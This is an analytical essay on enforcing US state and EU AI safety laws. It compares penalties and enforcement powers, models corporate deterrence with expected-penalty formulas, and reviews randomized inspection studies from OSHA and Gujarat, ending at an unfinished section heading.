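# Enforcing AI safety rules: what the evidence on deterring corporate noncompliance supports

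## The rules for AI companies and the penalties behind them

AI safety rules are laws that require companies to assess, disclose or limit the dangers of the artificial intelligence systems they build or use. For several years the leading AI companies made such commitments voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and later US state laws made some of these commitments mandatory, with penalties for breaking them. The penalties vary widely. In New York, a large AI company that fails to file a registration form will owe $1,000 a day, while a company that uses AI in a way the EU has banned can be fined 7% of its worldwide annual revenue.

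Most of these laws sort companies by role. A developer trains an AI model, and a frontier developer trains the most capable ones. A deployer is a company or public body that uses an AI system in its own work, such as an employer that ranks job applications or a bank that scores borrowers. One company can be both. Frontier developers are few and mostly rich. Deployers are numerous, and many are ordinary businesses that bought a piece of software. (The verb causes some confusion. In the state laws on frontier models, to "deploy" a model means to release it to outsiders, which is something a developer does.)

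A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Under California's SB 53, the first of the state laws on frontier models, the plan must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from using the model inside the company. The developer chooses the capability thresholds and safeguards itself.

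### Who the laws cover and what they can cost

California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a statute in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if, together with its affiliates, it had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's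 or user's control.

The same thresholds appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which is the text of the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). In all three states, smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they are exempt from the main fines because the penalty clauses name only large developers.

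Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about people's jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Colorado's definition of "developer" is broader than California's because it includes companies that only sell or substantially modify a tool. Many health-care companies are exempt from most of the law except when they make employment decisions. The state's older consumer protection statute sets the fine, which is up to $20,000 per violation in the version that FindLaw published as current in January 2025.

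| Law | Who can face a penalty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Attorney General, through the courts | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Attorney General, through the courts; an office in the Department of Financial Services for registration | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for registration failures | From January 1, 2027 |
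| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Attorney General, through the courts; the state emergency management agency for registration | Same amounts as New York | Registration from January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers of such models ("providers") | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2, 2025; Commission fines since August 2, 2026 |
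| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Providers, deployers, importers and distributors | National authorities | 3% or €15 million, whichever is higher | From December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; from August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
| EU AI Act: prohibited practices | Anyone who sells or uses a banned system | National authorities | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher | Ban since February 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2025 |
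| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers of covered decision tools | Attorney General | $20,000 per violation, counted separately for each consumer or transaction | From January 1, 2027 |

The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the rules on most high-risk systems, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay it. For small and medium-sized companies, the EU caps fines at the lower of the two amounts rather than the higher.

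California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer the state can fine, one with just over $500 million. For a developer with $20 billion, it is 0.005%, while the EU's 3% maximum would be $600 million. California and New York had both considered much larger fines. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists a cut in SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's reduction from $10 million and $30 million to the present $1 million and $3 million.

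How courts will count violations matters at least as much as the cap. California's act does not define a single violation, so a developer that skips a promised safety test on four models might owe one penalty or four. Colorado's consumer statute specifies how to count violations, and an employer that ran 10,000 applicants through a hiring tool without notice could in theory face 10,000 of them, with a ceiling of $200 million. On paper, a mid-sized deployer in Colorado may have more to lose than one of the world's richest AI developers would for a single violation in California.

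### What the enforcers can demand and what they can stop

A maximum fine matters only if somebody can find the violation, and the state laws on frontier models provide few ways to do that. California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue for a civil penalty, and the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. The act doesn't let either body inspect a developer, demand its test results or order it to suspend a model. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish. They must keep the full version for five years, but the act gives the state no routine right to read it. California's general laws may give the Attorney General further powers, because SB 53 leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. A lawsuit would also give the Attorney General access to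 some of the company's files, but would first require a reason to sue.

New York added a requirement that resembles a licence. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. However, the statement covers little beyond the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the act contains no procedure for refusing or revoking it. A company that ignored the requirement for a whole year would owe $365,000 plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The office itself is more promising. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal summary written after the governor signed the final version in March 2026, singles out the office for its authority to make rules. The office can consider further reporting requirements, including for information after an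 incident, but it has no express power to inspect a developer or halt a model.

Illinois copied the registration duty and its $1,000 daily penalty. It also requires yearly independent audits starting in 2028, which neither of the other two states does, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor sees unredacted material, but the report that goes to the state is redacted.

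The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can fine the developer of a general-purpose model, demand documents, run its own evaluation of the model (with access to the source code if need be), and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. National authorities hold similar powers over high-risk systems, including access to technical documentation and training data. Once the high-risk rules start, these authorities will be able to use their powers against deployers as well as developers.

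Colorado's Attorney General has broad legal powers but almost no staff. SB 26-189 makes a violation a deceptive trade practice, so the Attorney General can use the investigative powers in consumer protection law. With reasonable cause for suspicion, the Attorney General can require sworn statements and examine records (Public.Law, *Section 6-1-107*), and can subpoena witnesses and documents (Justia, *2018 Colorado Revised Statutes*, 2018). A court can then prohibit the practice through an injunction (Public.Law, *C.R.S. Section 6-1-110*). Some of these provisions fit AI awkwardly, since the clause on sworn statements refers to the "sale or advertisement of property". Even so, Colorado has a clearer route to stopping a hiring tool than California's SB 53 provides for stopping a frontier model.

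The obstacle to enforcement in Colorado is a lack of money. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of one employee. Until 2030, the Attorney General must also give a company notice and 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. A deployer that breaks the rules through ignorance therefore loses nothing by waiting for the notice. That may be reasonable for a small landlord who did not know about the law, but it also means the $20,000 penalty will seldom deter a first offence.

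### How a penalty is supposed to change behaviour

Research on enforcement separates two things that a would-be violator might worry about. Certainty is the probability that the authorities detect and punish a violation. Severity is how much the violator loses once punished, and it can include lost customers or a suspended product along with the fine. Multiplying the two gives the expected penalty:

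expected penalty = probability of punishment × loss if punished

A $1 million fine with a 5% chance of punishment and a $100,000 fine with a 50% chance both carry an expected penalty of $50,000. Whether companies respond to the two fines in the same way is an empirical question. The answer matters a good deal for policy because legislators can raise a fine by changing one line in a statute, while raising the chance of detection requires inspectors, auditors and years of funding.

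Specific deterrence is the effect of an inspection or penalty on the later conduct of the company that received it, and general deterrence is the effect on everyone else. If Colorado fines an employer over its hiring software, specific deterrence is that employer cleaning up its process, and general deterrence is other employers reading about the case and checking their own software. An agency with 0.4 of an employee has to rely almost entirely on general deterrence, since it will never reach most deployers directly. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an enforcer could in principle inspect each of them every year.

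### Three kinds of breach

The laws in the table cover three forms of misconduct that have little in common from an enforcer's point of view. A company can fail to publish or report something, publish a safety framework and then not follow it, or comply with every formal duty and still cause serious harm.

Anyone can check online whether a large developer has published its framework, so detection of a failure to publish is easy and almost certain, and even a modest daily fine might be enough to deter it. Failures to report incidents are harder to detect because outsiders cannot tell a concealed incident from no incident. The enforcer then depends on someone inside the company coming forward.

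A developer that breaks its own safety framework leaves even fewer public traces. Suppose a developer promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that scores above a set level. Under pressure to release, it runs only half the tests. Its website still shows the promise, and the evidence that the developer broke it is in internal logs and messages. All three states can fine a large developer for this, but someone has to get access to those records first.

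Another difficulty is that the developer wrote the rule. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report by John Bailey, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That seems right, but a penalty for breaking promises also gives a company a reason to promise less. A framework that commits the developer to "appropriate safeguards" is very hard to violate, and a developer may rewrite an inconvenient commitment if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

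In *Trust but Verify*, the policy researchers Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify the companies' claims. They also stress that the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy, which is a fair defence of its low fines. But the law's text lets the state inspect very little, so their account of verification fits the law's aim better than its text.

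The state laws on frontier models are least useful when a developer has formally complied and harm still occurs. If a model helped someone kill 60 people, and its developer had followed its framework, made no misleading statements and reported the incident on time, SB 53 would impose no penalty. Victims would have to sue under ordinary liability law. New York's act does not let private parties sue over violations, and it leaves developers free to argue that someone else caused the damage.

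Colorado handles this kind of breach better, at least for discrimination. Complying with SB 26-189 is no defence under any other law, and when a tool leads to unlawful discrimination, courts divide the fault between its developer and deployer. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts onto the other, except in some cases where the deployer used the tool in a way the developer never intended. The EU goes further in another respect, since its national authorities can require corrective action on a high-risk system that endangers people even if it meets every rule.

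Legislators who want better compliance can pay for audits and inspections, raise fines, threaten to suspend a company's permission to operate, or make executives personally liable. They are unlikely to do all of these well at once, so they have to decide which to rely on most for each type of company. A fine that a frontier developer would hardly notice could close a small deployer, and an inspector who can visit every frontier developer in a year will never be able to visit every employer that uses an AI hiring tool.

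## How a company weighs the chance of being caught against the size of the penalty

The expected penalty is only one side of a company's calculation. On the other side is what the company gains by breaking the rule, such as the cost of tests it doesn't run or the extra weeks of sales from an early release. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that the economist first published in 1968, argued that offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits and not in their basic motives. The essay covers tax evasion and white-collar crime along with robbery, so it carries over to companies fairly easily:

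a company complies if p × (F + R) ≥ g

Here p is the probability of punishment, F is the fine, R is the company's other losses from punishment (lost customers, legal fees, a suspended product) and g is its gain from violating. Dividing both sides by F + R gives the lowest probability of punishment that will deter the company:

threshold = g / (F + R)

*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005) uses the same condition without R. The gain, g, can simply be money saved, such as the price of pollution equipment that a factory never bought.

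The formula assumes that a company cares only about money, which isn't true of many companies. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Alm and Shimshack's survey of research on pollution, workplace safety and tax, concludes that inspections and sanctions have important deterrent effects but cannot explain all of the observed behaviour. The formula is therefore a poor way to predict what a particular company will do. It is better for identifying penalties that could not deter a company concerned only with profit.

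### Two invented companies

A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover could save $50 million by skipping tests its safety framework promises. A hypothetical deployer could save $40,000 by not checking its hiring software, but would face a $100,000 fine (for example, for five violations at Colorado's maximum). The gains and the other losses in the table are made up.

| Company and penalty | Gain from violating | Total loss if punished | Threshold |
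|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: $1 million fine | $50 million | $1 million | None; even certain punishment is too cheap |
| Developer: $1 million fine, and a court makes it run the tests after all | $50 million | $51 million | 98% |
| Developer: $1 million fine and $199 million in lost business | $50 million | $200 million | 25% |
| Developer: fine of 3% of turnover | $50 million | $600 million | 8.3% |
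| Deployer: $100,000 fine | $40,000 | $100,000 | 40% |
| Deployer: $100,000 fine and a lost contract worth $60,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 | 25% |

A $1 million fine would deter the developer here only if a court counted at least 50 violations or the developer feared losing something much bigger than the fine. A fine at the EU's 3% maximum is enough if the developer expects at least a one-in-twelve chance of being punished.

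The deployer's fine is two and a half times what the deployer saves, so it deters only if the authorities punish at least two in five such violations. An agency with 0.4 of an employee will fall far short of that rate. The EU fine is twelve times the developer's gain, so the developer's threshold is much lower. Because the threshold depends on the ratio of the penalty to the gain, a fine that looks large to the public can still be a poor deterrent.

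### Why rare, enormous fines look cheap

A risk-neutral company, which cares only about the average outcome, treats doubling the probability of punishment the same as doubling the loss. If the developer above faced a 5% chance of a $600 million fine, its expected penalty would be $30 million, and it would skip the tests. Raising the probability to 10% or the fine to $1.2 billion would raise the expected penalty to $60 million, and the developer would run the tests.

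Raising the chance of being caught costs the government more than raising the fine, because inspectors must be paid, while a fine only moves money from the company to the state. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to push the probability of punishment close to zero and make the fine enormous. Polinsky and Shavell reason that if a fine is smaller than the offender's total wealth, the state can raise it and cut spending on enforcement until the expected fine is back where it was. Behaviour doesn't change but the state saves money, so it should keep doing this until the fine takes everything the offender has. A regulator that checks one hiring tool in five and fines violators $200,000 could instead check one in fifty and fine them $2 million, for perhaps a tenth of the inspection budget.

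If the probability of punishment is fixed, Polinsky and Shavell set the ideal fine at the harm divided by that probability. A violation that does $30 million of harm and is punished one time in ten should carry a fine of $300 million. They thought real fines were often far too low by this standard, and noted that corporate health and safety fines were frequently tiny next to the companies' assets.

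According to the theory, a government with weak powers to detect violations should compensate with large fines, but the US state laws on frontier models combine weak powers with small fines.

### Where the trade between certainty and severity fails

The argument for rare, huge fines holds only if companies are risk-neutral, rich enough to pay, well informed and run by people who will still be there when the fine arrives, and each of these conditions can fail.

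Becker himself showed that two fines with the same average cost can deter differently, depending on the offender's attitude to risk. The expected utility of an offence, or its average value to the offender, is p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where p is the chance of being punished, F is the fine, Y is the offender's income including the gain, and U is how much the offender values a given sum. Consider a deployer worth $250,000 whose owner values wealth by its square root, a common way to represent caution about money. A 40% chance of a $90,000 fine and a 15% chance of a $240,000 fine both cost $36,000 on average, but the owner would pay $38,400 to avoid the first risk and $56,400 to avoid the second.

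For cautious companies, then, severity deters more than certainty does. Polinsky and Shavell nonetheless conclude that the best fine for cautious offenders is usually below the maximum, because heavy risk harms the people who bear it, including anyone a court punishes by mistake.

Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity. Judges have long believed that certainty deters better, and Becker inferred from this that offenders must enjoy risk. The inference is shaky, since offenders who ignore distant punishments or misjudge their chances of being caught could behave the same way. A large company whose shareholders own many other stocks is probably close to risk-neutral, but a developer that expects to be ruined if a rival releases first may be willing to gamble.

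#### Companies that cannot pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns, and lawyers call it judgment-proof when it could not pay a penalty or damages as large as the harm it caused. A deployer that owns $250,000 and saves $40,000 by breaking a rule will break it whenever its chance of punishment is below 16%, however large the statutory fine. For a developer that has $20 billion in assets and saves $50 million, the threshold is 0.25%, or one in 400. Very large fines can therefore replace inspections for rich developers, but there are so few of them that a regulator could afford to inspect them all anyway. Such fines cannot replace inspections for small deployers, where doing so would save the regulator the most money.

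Some AI companies could pay the damages they might owe, but others could not. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof problem, because many of the providers are young companies with little money that could owe their users far more than they own. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A developer whose revenue is just above the states' $500 million threshold might well be unable to.

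Even the richest developer could cause more harm than it could pay for, which is a reason for a law to punish risky conduct rather than wait for harm. Polinsky and Shavell describe a company that stores chemicals in a substandard tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The state can fine the company $10 million after a spill or $1 million for using the tank. If punishment is certain, the two fines deter equally well as long as the company can pay them, but a company with $2 million can pay only the second.

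Suppose that skipping safety tests saves a developer $50 million but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million. But a developer with $20 billion can lose no more than that in the disaster, so its expected liability is only $20 million, and it skips the tests. A $100 million fine for skipping the tests would deter it if punishment were certain. That is a good reason to punish broken safety commitments directly instead of relying on lawsuits after a catastrophe. The drawback is that skipped tests are harder to detect than catastrophes, because someone has to look for them.

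#### Delay and departing managers

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, assumed that a professional criminal calculates the present value of future gains and costs. Finance departments do this routinely. If the $600 million fine arrives five years after the violation and the developer discounts future money at 15% a year, the fine is worth about $298 million when the developer decides whether to comply, which raises the threshold from 8.3% to about 17%. Delay shrinks the expected penalty by the same share whether the government raises the chance of a fine or its size, so delay alone doesn't favour certainty over severity. It does favour certainty if a larger fine gives the company a reason to drag out the case.

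A more serious difficulty is that managers may leave before the fine arrives. Suppose an executive will earn a $2 million bonus for releasing a model on time, plans to leave in two years, and expects any fine to take four years to arrive. Doubling the company's fine would not change this executive's incentives, but faster detection might, since the company could still withhold the bonus.

Polinsky and Shavell would reply that owners who expect a fine have good reason to write better contracts, such as ones that defer bonuses or let the company take them back. In their model, a fine on the company normally reaches its employees through such contracts. They also accept that the threat of losing pay or a job may be too weak to stop some misconduct, which is one argument for making individuals liable.

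#### Misjudged odds and mistaken verdicts

Companies act on their own estimate of the chance of being caught, and the true chance is hard to know. The maximum fine is printed in the statute, but the chance of detection depends on budgets and priorities that the enforcer may not disclose. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if people take a year to notice that the probability has risen from 10% to 15%, the extra inspectors will deter few violations in that year. People might also treat every small probability as about 1%, in which case raising the true figure from 0.5% to 1% achieves nothing. These examples count against small, unpublicized increases in enforcement. Companies also have few past cases from which to estimate their chances of being caught under laws that took effect in 2026 or will do so in 2027.

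Wrong verdicts weaken deterrence because clearing guilty companies lowers the expected penalty for violating, and punishing innocent ones makes complying less worthwhile. Polinsky and Shavell account for this by multiplying the expected fine by one minus the sum of the two error rates. If investigations clear 20% of guilty developers and condemn 10% of innocent ones, 70% of the deterrent effect remains, and the developer's threshold under the EU fine rises from 8.3% to about 12%. Errors of this size seem quite possible because measurements of what an AI model can do are noisy.

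A very large fine can also lower the probability of punishment. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high. Polinsky and Shavell add that heavy sanctions may lead offenders to work harder at avoiding detection. A developer facing a $600 million fine can afford excellent lawyers and has a strong reason to keep awkward test results out of its records.

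### Keeping worse violations costlier than lesser ones

A company that decides to break a rule must also decide how seriously to break it. Marginal deterrence is the effect of penalties on that second decision. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well take $5,000. By contrast, Polinsky and Shavell describe a polluter whose expected fine rises from $100 for dumping one gallon of waste to $500 for dumping five, so each extra gallon adds to what it expects to pay.

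Suppose the developer can save $35 million by skipping its less important tests, or $50 million by skipping all of them. If the expected penalty is $30 million either way, it gains $5 million by skipping some and $20 million by skipping all, so it skips all. If the expected penalty for skipping only the less important tests is reduced to $10 million, the developer gains $25 million by skipping just those. That is more than the $20 million it would gain by skipping all, so it runs the most important tests.

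The lower penalty deters fewer companies from the lesser violation. A second developer that would save only $20 million by skipping the less important tests would have complied under the $30 million penalty, but it doesn't under the lower one. Polinsky and Shavell show that, in their model, some leniency towards the lesser violation is still worthwhile when the state can't fully deter the worse one. Raising the penalty for the worse violation would avoid this trade-off, but only if the statute allows a higher penalty and the company has enough assets to pay it.

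Imposing the maximum fine for every violation creates another problem, because minor and serious violations then carry the same penalty. A low cap creates a similar problem. Under a $1 million maximum, the fines for a late report and a concealed disaster can differ by at most $1 million per violation, which will hardly matter to a developer with $50 million at stake.

Enforcers can also investigate more serious violations more thoroughly, so that the chance of detection rises with the harm. That is difficult when a single search uncovers violations of every severity. An inspector who opens a developer's test logs, for example, has much the same chance of finding a small omission as a large one. In such cases, Polinsky and Shavell have the fine rise with the harm until it reaches the most the offender can pay.

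### What models of AI regulation assume about enforcement

Economists and computer scientists have begun to build formal models of AI rules, and many of their conclusions depend on their assumptions about enforcement. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies one developer that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. The businesses bear the cost when the model misbehaves, such as when a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice. The developer benefits from making the model safer only through the access fees it can negotiate, so it may invest too little in safety. A legal minimum safety level raises investment, but a very strict one may slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

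Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that companies meet the legal minimum. This amounts to assuming perfect enforcement, so the result can't be applied to a law with weak penalties. A profit-maximising developer, like the one Tsoy models, would ignore the minimum if meeting it cost $50 million and breaking it cost $1 million.

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) model a regulator that has imperfect evidence. A developer pays a fee to enter the market, the regulator tests its system from the outside, and the result determines the highest price the developer may charge. A penalty based on the test result works in much the same way. The regulator wants every non-compliant developer to expect a loss and stay out, and every compliant one to expect a profit and enter.

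Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme exists only if any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant and the set of non-compliant results includes its boundary. Many sensible rules fail the first condition. Suppose a hiring tool must be more than 80% accurate for men and for women. One model scores 95% for men and 70% for women, and another scores the reverse. Both fail, but a company that sends each applicant to one of the two at random, with equal probability, scores 82.5% for both groups and passes without improving either model. The regulator can tighten the rule to exclude such mixtures, but this will also exclude some companies that honestly comply. Checklists with several requirements tend to have the same weakness.

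The tests in this model are noisy, but every company that enters has to take one. Universal testing is a reasonable assumption for frontier developers, but not for thousands of employers that use hiring software.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits that check whether a company has removed particular people's data from a trained AI system. A more intensive audit is more likely to catch a violation but costs the auditor more. A company that fails pays a fine and also loses some of its system's usefulness when it has to remove the data properly, which corresponds to R in the formula above. The model assumes a well-informed auditor, who already knows how the system's performance responds to the removal and how much data is involved. The paper suggests that this information could come from EU registries and the investigative powers in European privacy law, but California's SB 53 provides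 nothing comparable.

In all of these models except the last, the enforcer follows a fixed plan. In inspection games, the enforcer reacts to what companies do. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the standard version, in which an inspector pays a cost to inspect and earns a reward for each violation found. In equilibrium, the inspection rate equals the offender's gain divided by the punishment. For the developer above, that is $50 million divided by $600 million, or 8.3%, the same as its threshold. The violation rate depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. If an inspection costs $200,000 and the agency values a caught violation at $1 million, companies violate 20% of the time. Doubling the fine halves the inspection rate but leaves the violation rate unchanged.

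*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game where one AI model audits another's work, and notes that researchers dispute whether it holds when the game is repeated or has more players. The paradox also depends on an inspector who cuts back as soon as finding violations is no longer worth the cost. A public agency with a fixed yearly budget doesn't quite behave that way, at least in the short run, though a legislature might well use a higher fine as an excuse not to hire inspectors. The game does support making inspections cheaper, for example by requiring developers to keep test logs in a form an outsider can check. If the cost of an inspection fell from $200,000 to $100,000, the violation rate in the example would fall from 20% to 10% with no change in the fine.

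## Inspections and the probability of detection

The inspection game assumes that companies respond to their chance of getting caught. Testing whether real companies do is difficult because regulators usually send inspectors where they expect trouble. Inspected companies therefore have worse records than others, so a simple comparison can make inspections look useless or even harmful. Comparing a company before and after a visit can make inspections look more effective than they are, because a factory inspected after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year anyway. The best evidence comes from programmes that chose at random whom to inspect.

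### Random inspections of American workplaces

Between 2001 and 2010, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used lotteries to decide which workplaces to inspect in a given year, choosing among those with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded a study of these lotteries, reports results for 13,251 workplaces, mostly factories, transport and warehousing firms, and nursing homes. Over four years, workplaces selected for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries (ones that keep a worker off the job) than those not selected. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the result falls just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

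Inspectors reached only about 80% of the selected workplaces. Among those they reached, serious injuries fell by 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. They also visited 24% of the unselected workplaces within the following three years, which made the two groups more alike and the estimated effect too small. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later put the effect at 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection over five years. One advantage of the 4% estimate is that the researchers committed to the method in advance. The true effect probably lies between the two. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $1,400 to $4,300 for each serious injury it prevented, which is cheap on either estimate.

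In an earlier study, *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces randomly inspected by Cal/OSHA, California's own safety agency, with 409 similar ones it had not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 2% to 18% for injury rates and 8% to 51% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close.

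Cal/OSHA picked the workplaces at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it picked from, so they built a comparison group by matching each inspected company to an uninspected one in the same industry and region. For this reason, the US Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, classes it as nonexperimental and rates its evidence as moderate. Inspectors could also skip some selected workplaces, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group. But injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a hidden difference between them less likely.

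Both studies measure specific deterrence. If OSHA's existence makes every employer more careful, injuries fall in both groups and the comparison does not capture the improvement. The total benefit of having inspectors could therefore be considerably larger than 4% or 9%.

The studies also can't separate the effect of fearing punishment from the effect of advice. An inspector who points out an unguarded saw may prevent an injury even if the owner never worried about a fine. Advice could also help an employer that bought a hiring tool and doesn't understand its legal duties, but the staff of a frontier developer will usually know more about their model than any inspector. Inspections of frontier developers would have to work mainly by finding things the company would rather not disclose.

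### Why doubling inspections achieved little in Gujarat

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to randomly assign extra inspections to half of a sample of 960 highly polluting industrial plants. The extra inspections lasted about two years and ran alongside a separate experiment with private auditors. Each plant assigned to them was to get at least one visit a year and, in each of the other three quarters, a 66% chance of another. New inspection teams received a random list of plants each morning. The pollution limits and penalties stayed the same.

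Inspections rose from 1.40 to 3.24 a year, and the regulator cited more than twice as many violations. Independent teams, mostly from university engineering departments, then measured the plants' emissions under a promise that the regulator wouldn't use the results. In the comparison group, 61% of readings were within the legal limits. The extra inspections raised that share by about four percentage points (p = 0.087). Average pollution fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

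The extra inspections seem to have had little effect on average pollution because of how the regulator used its penalties. It could cut off a plant's water and electricity, and a typical closure lasted 24 days, but it largely kept such measures for plants that exceeded a limit by a factor of five or more. The extra inspections found almost no additional plants of this kind (the regulator detected 35 in the group with extra inspections and 33 in the comparison group), apparently because it already knew who the worst polluters were. The extra inspections mostly found plants with smaller violations, which led to citations and warnings but no significant increase in closures or orders to install equipment. Most of the improvement came from plants that had been only slightly over a limit, so it did little to lower the average.

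In the formula p × (F + R), the experiment raised p for hundreds of plants whose F + R was close to zero. People at the plants also noticed only part of the increase in inspections. When asked about 2010, those at plants with extra inspections recalled 0.71 more visits than those at other plants, less than half the true difference.

Adding inspectors to enforce California's frontier AI law could also do little to improve compliance, since the hypothetical developer would skip its tests even if it were certain to be fined $1 million.

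Research without random assignment has found more evidence of deterrence. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack 2007), a review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), concluded that monitoring and enforcement produce substantial specific and general deterrence, and that they may cut emissions significantly even where most plants already comply. Weaker methods may explain some of the difference between this research and the Gujarat result. Some of the difference may be real, because much of the research Shimshack reviewed measured the combined effect of inspections and the penalties that followed them, and in Gujarat the costly penalties didn't increase.

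### Random or targeted visits

The Gujarat experiment added inspections and also took away the regulator's choice of where to send them. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, uses a mathematical model to separate the effects of these two changes. In the model, the regulator has a rough signal of how much each plant pollutes and sends inspectors where it expects them to reduce pollution most. In simulations with the model fitted to the experiment's data, the same number of inspections led to three times as much pollution abatement when the regulator chose the plants as when they were chosen at random.

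The exact ratio depends on the model, which assumes that the regulator is trying to cut pollution. A corrupt or lazy regulator with the same freedom might avoid the worst plants. But the raw counts of extreme polluters are consistent with the simulation, and so is the regulator's actual behaviour. Half of the plants got fewer than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator's information was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

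American workplace inspections show how much a regulator could gain from better targeting. OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), an article by Johnson, Levine and Toffel in The Regulatory Review. OSHA tends to pick workplaces with bad injury records, but past injuries are an imperfect guide to current danger, and the most dangerous workplaces aren't always the ones that inspections improve most. Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to predict both how many injuries a workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing those with the highest predicted injuries would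 have done nearly as well. They estimate that either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade they studied.

Those predictions were possible only because OSHA had inspected some workplaces at random, which let the researchers separate the effect of a visit from the reasons for making it. A new regulator of AI hiring tools would have neither such data nor the Gujarat regulator's long familiarity with local plants. It could start by using obvious signals to target inspections, such as complaints and the number of applicants a tool screens, while reserving perhaps a fifth of its visits for deployers chosen at random. The random visits would show how common violations are among companies that nobody complains about. They would also keep deployers with clean records from assuming they will never be inspected.

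There are so few frontier developers that the choice of which company to inspect hardly matters. But an inspector still has to choose which models, teams and records to examine inside each one, and the reasoning about choosing companies applies to that choice too.

### What happens when companies know the schedule

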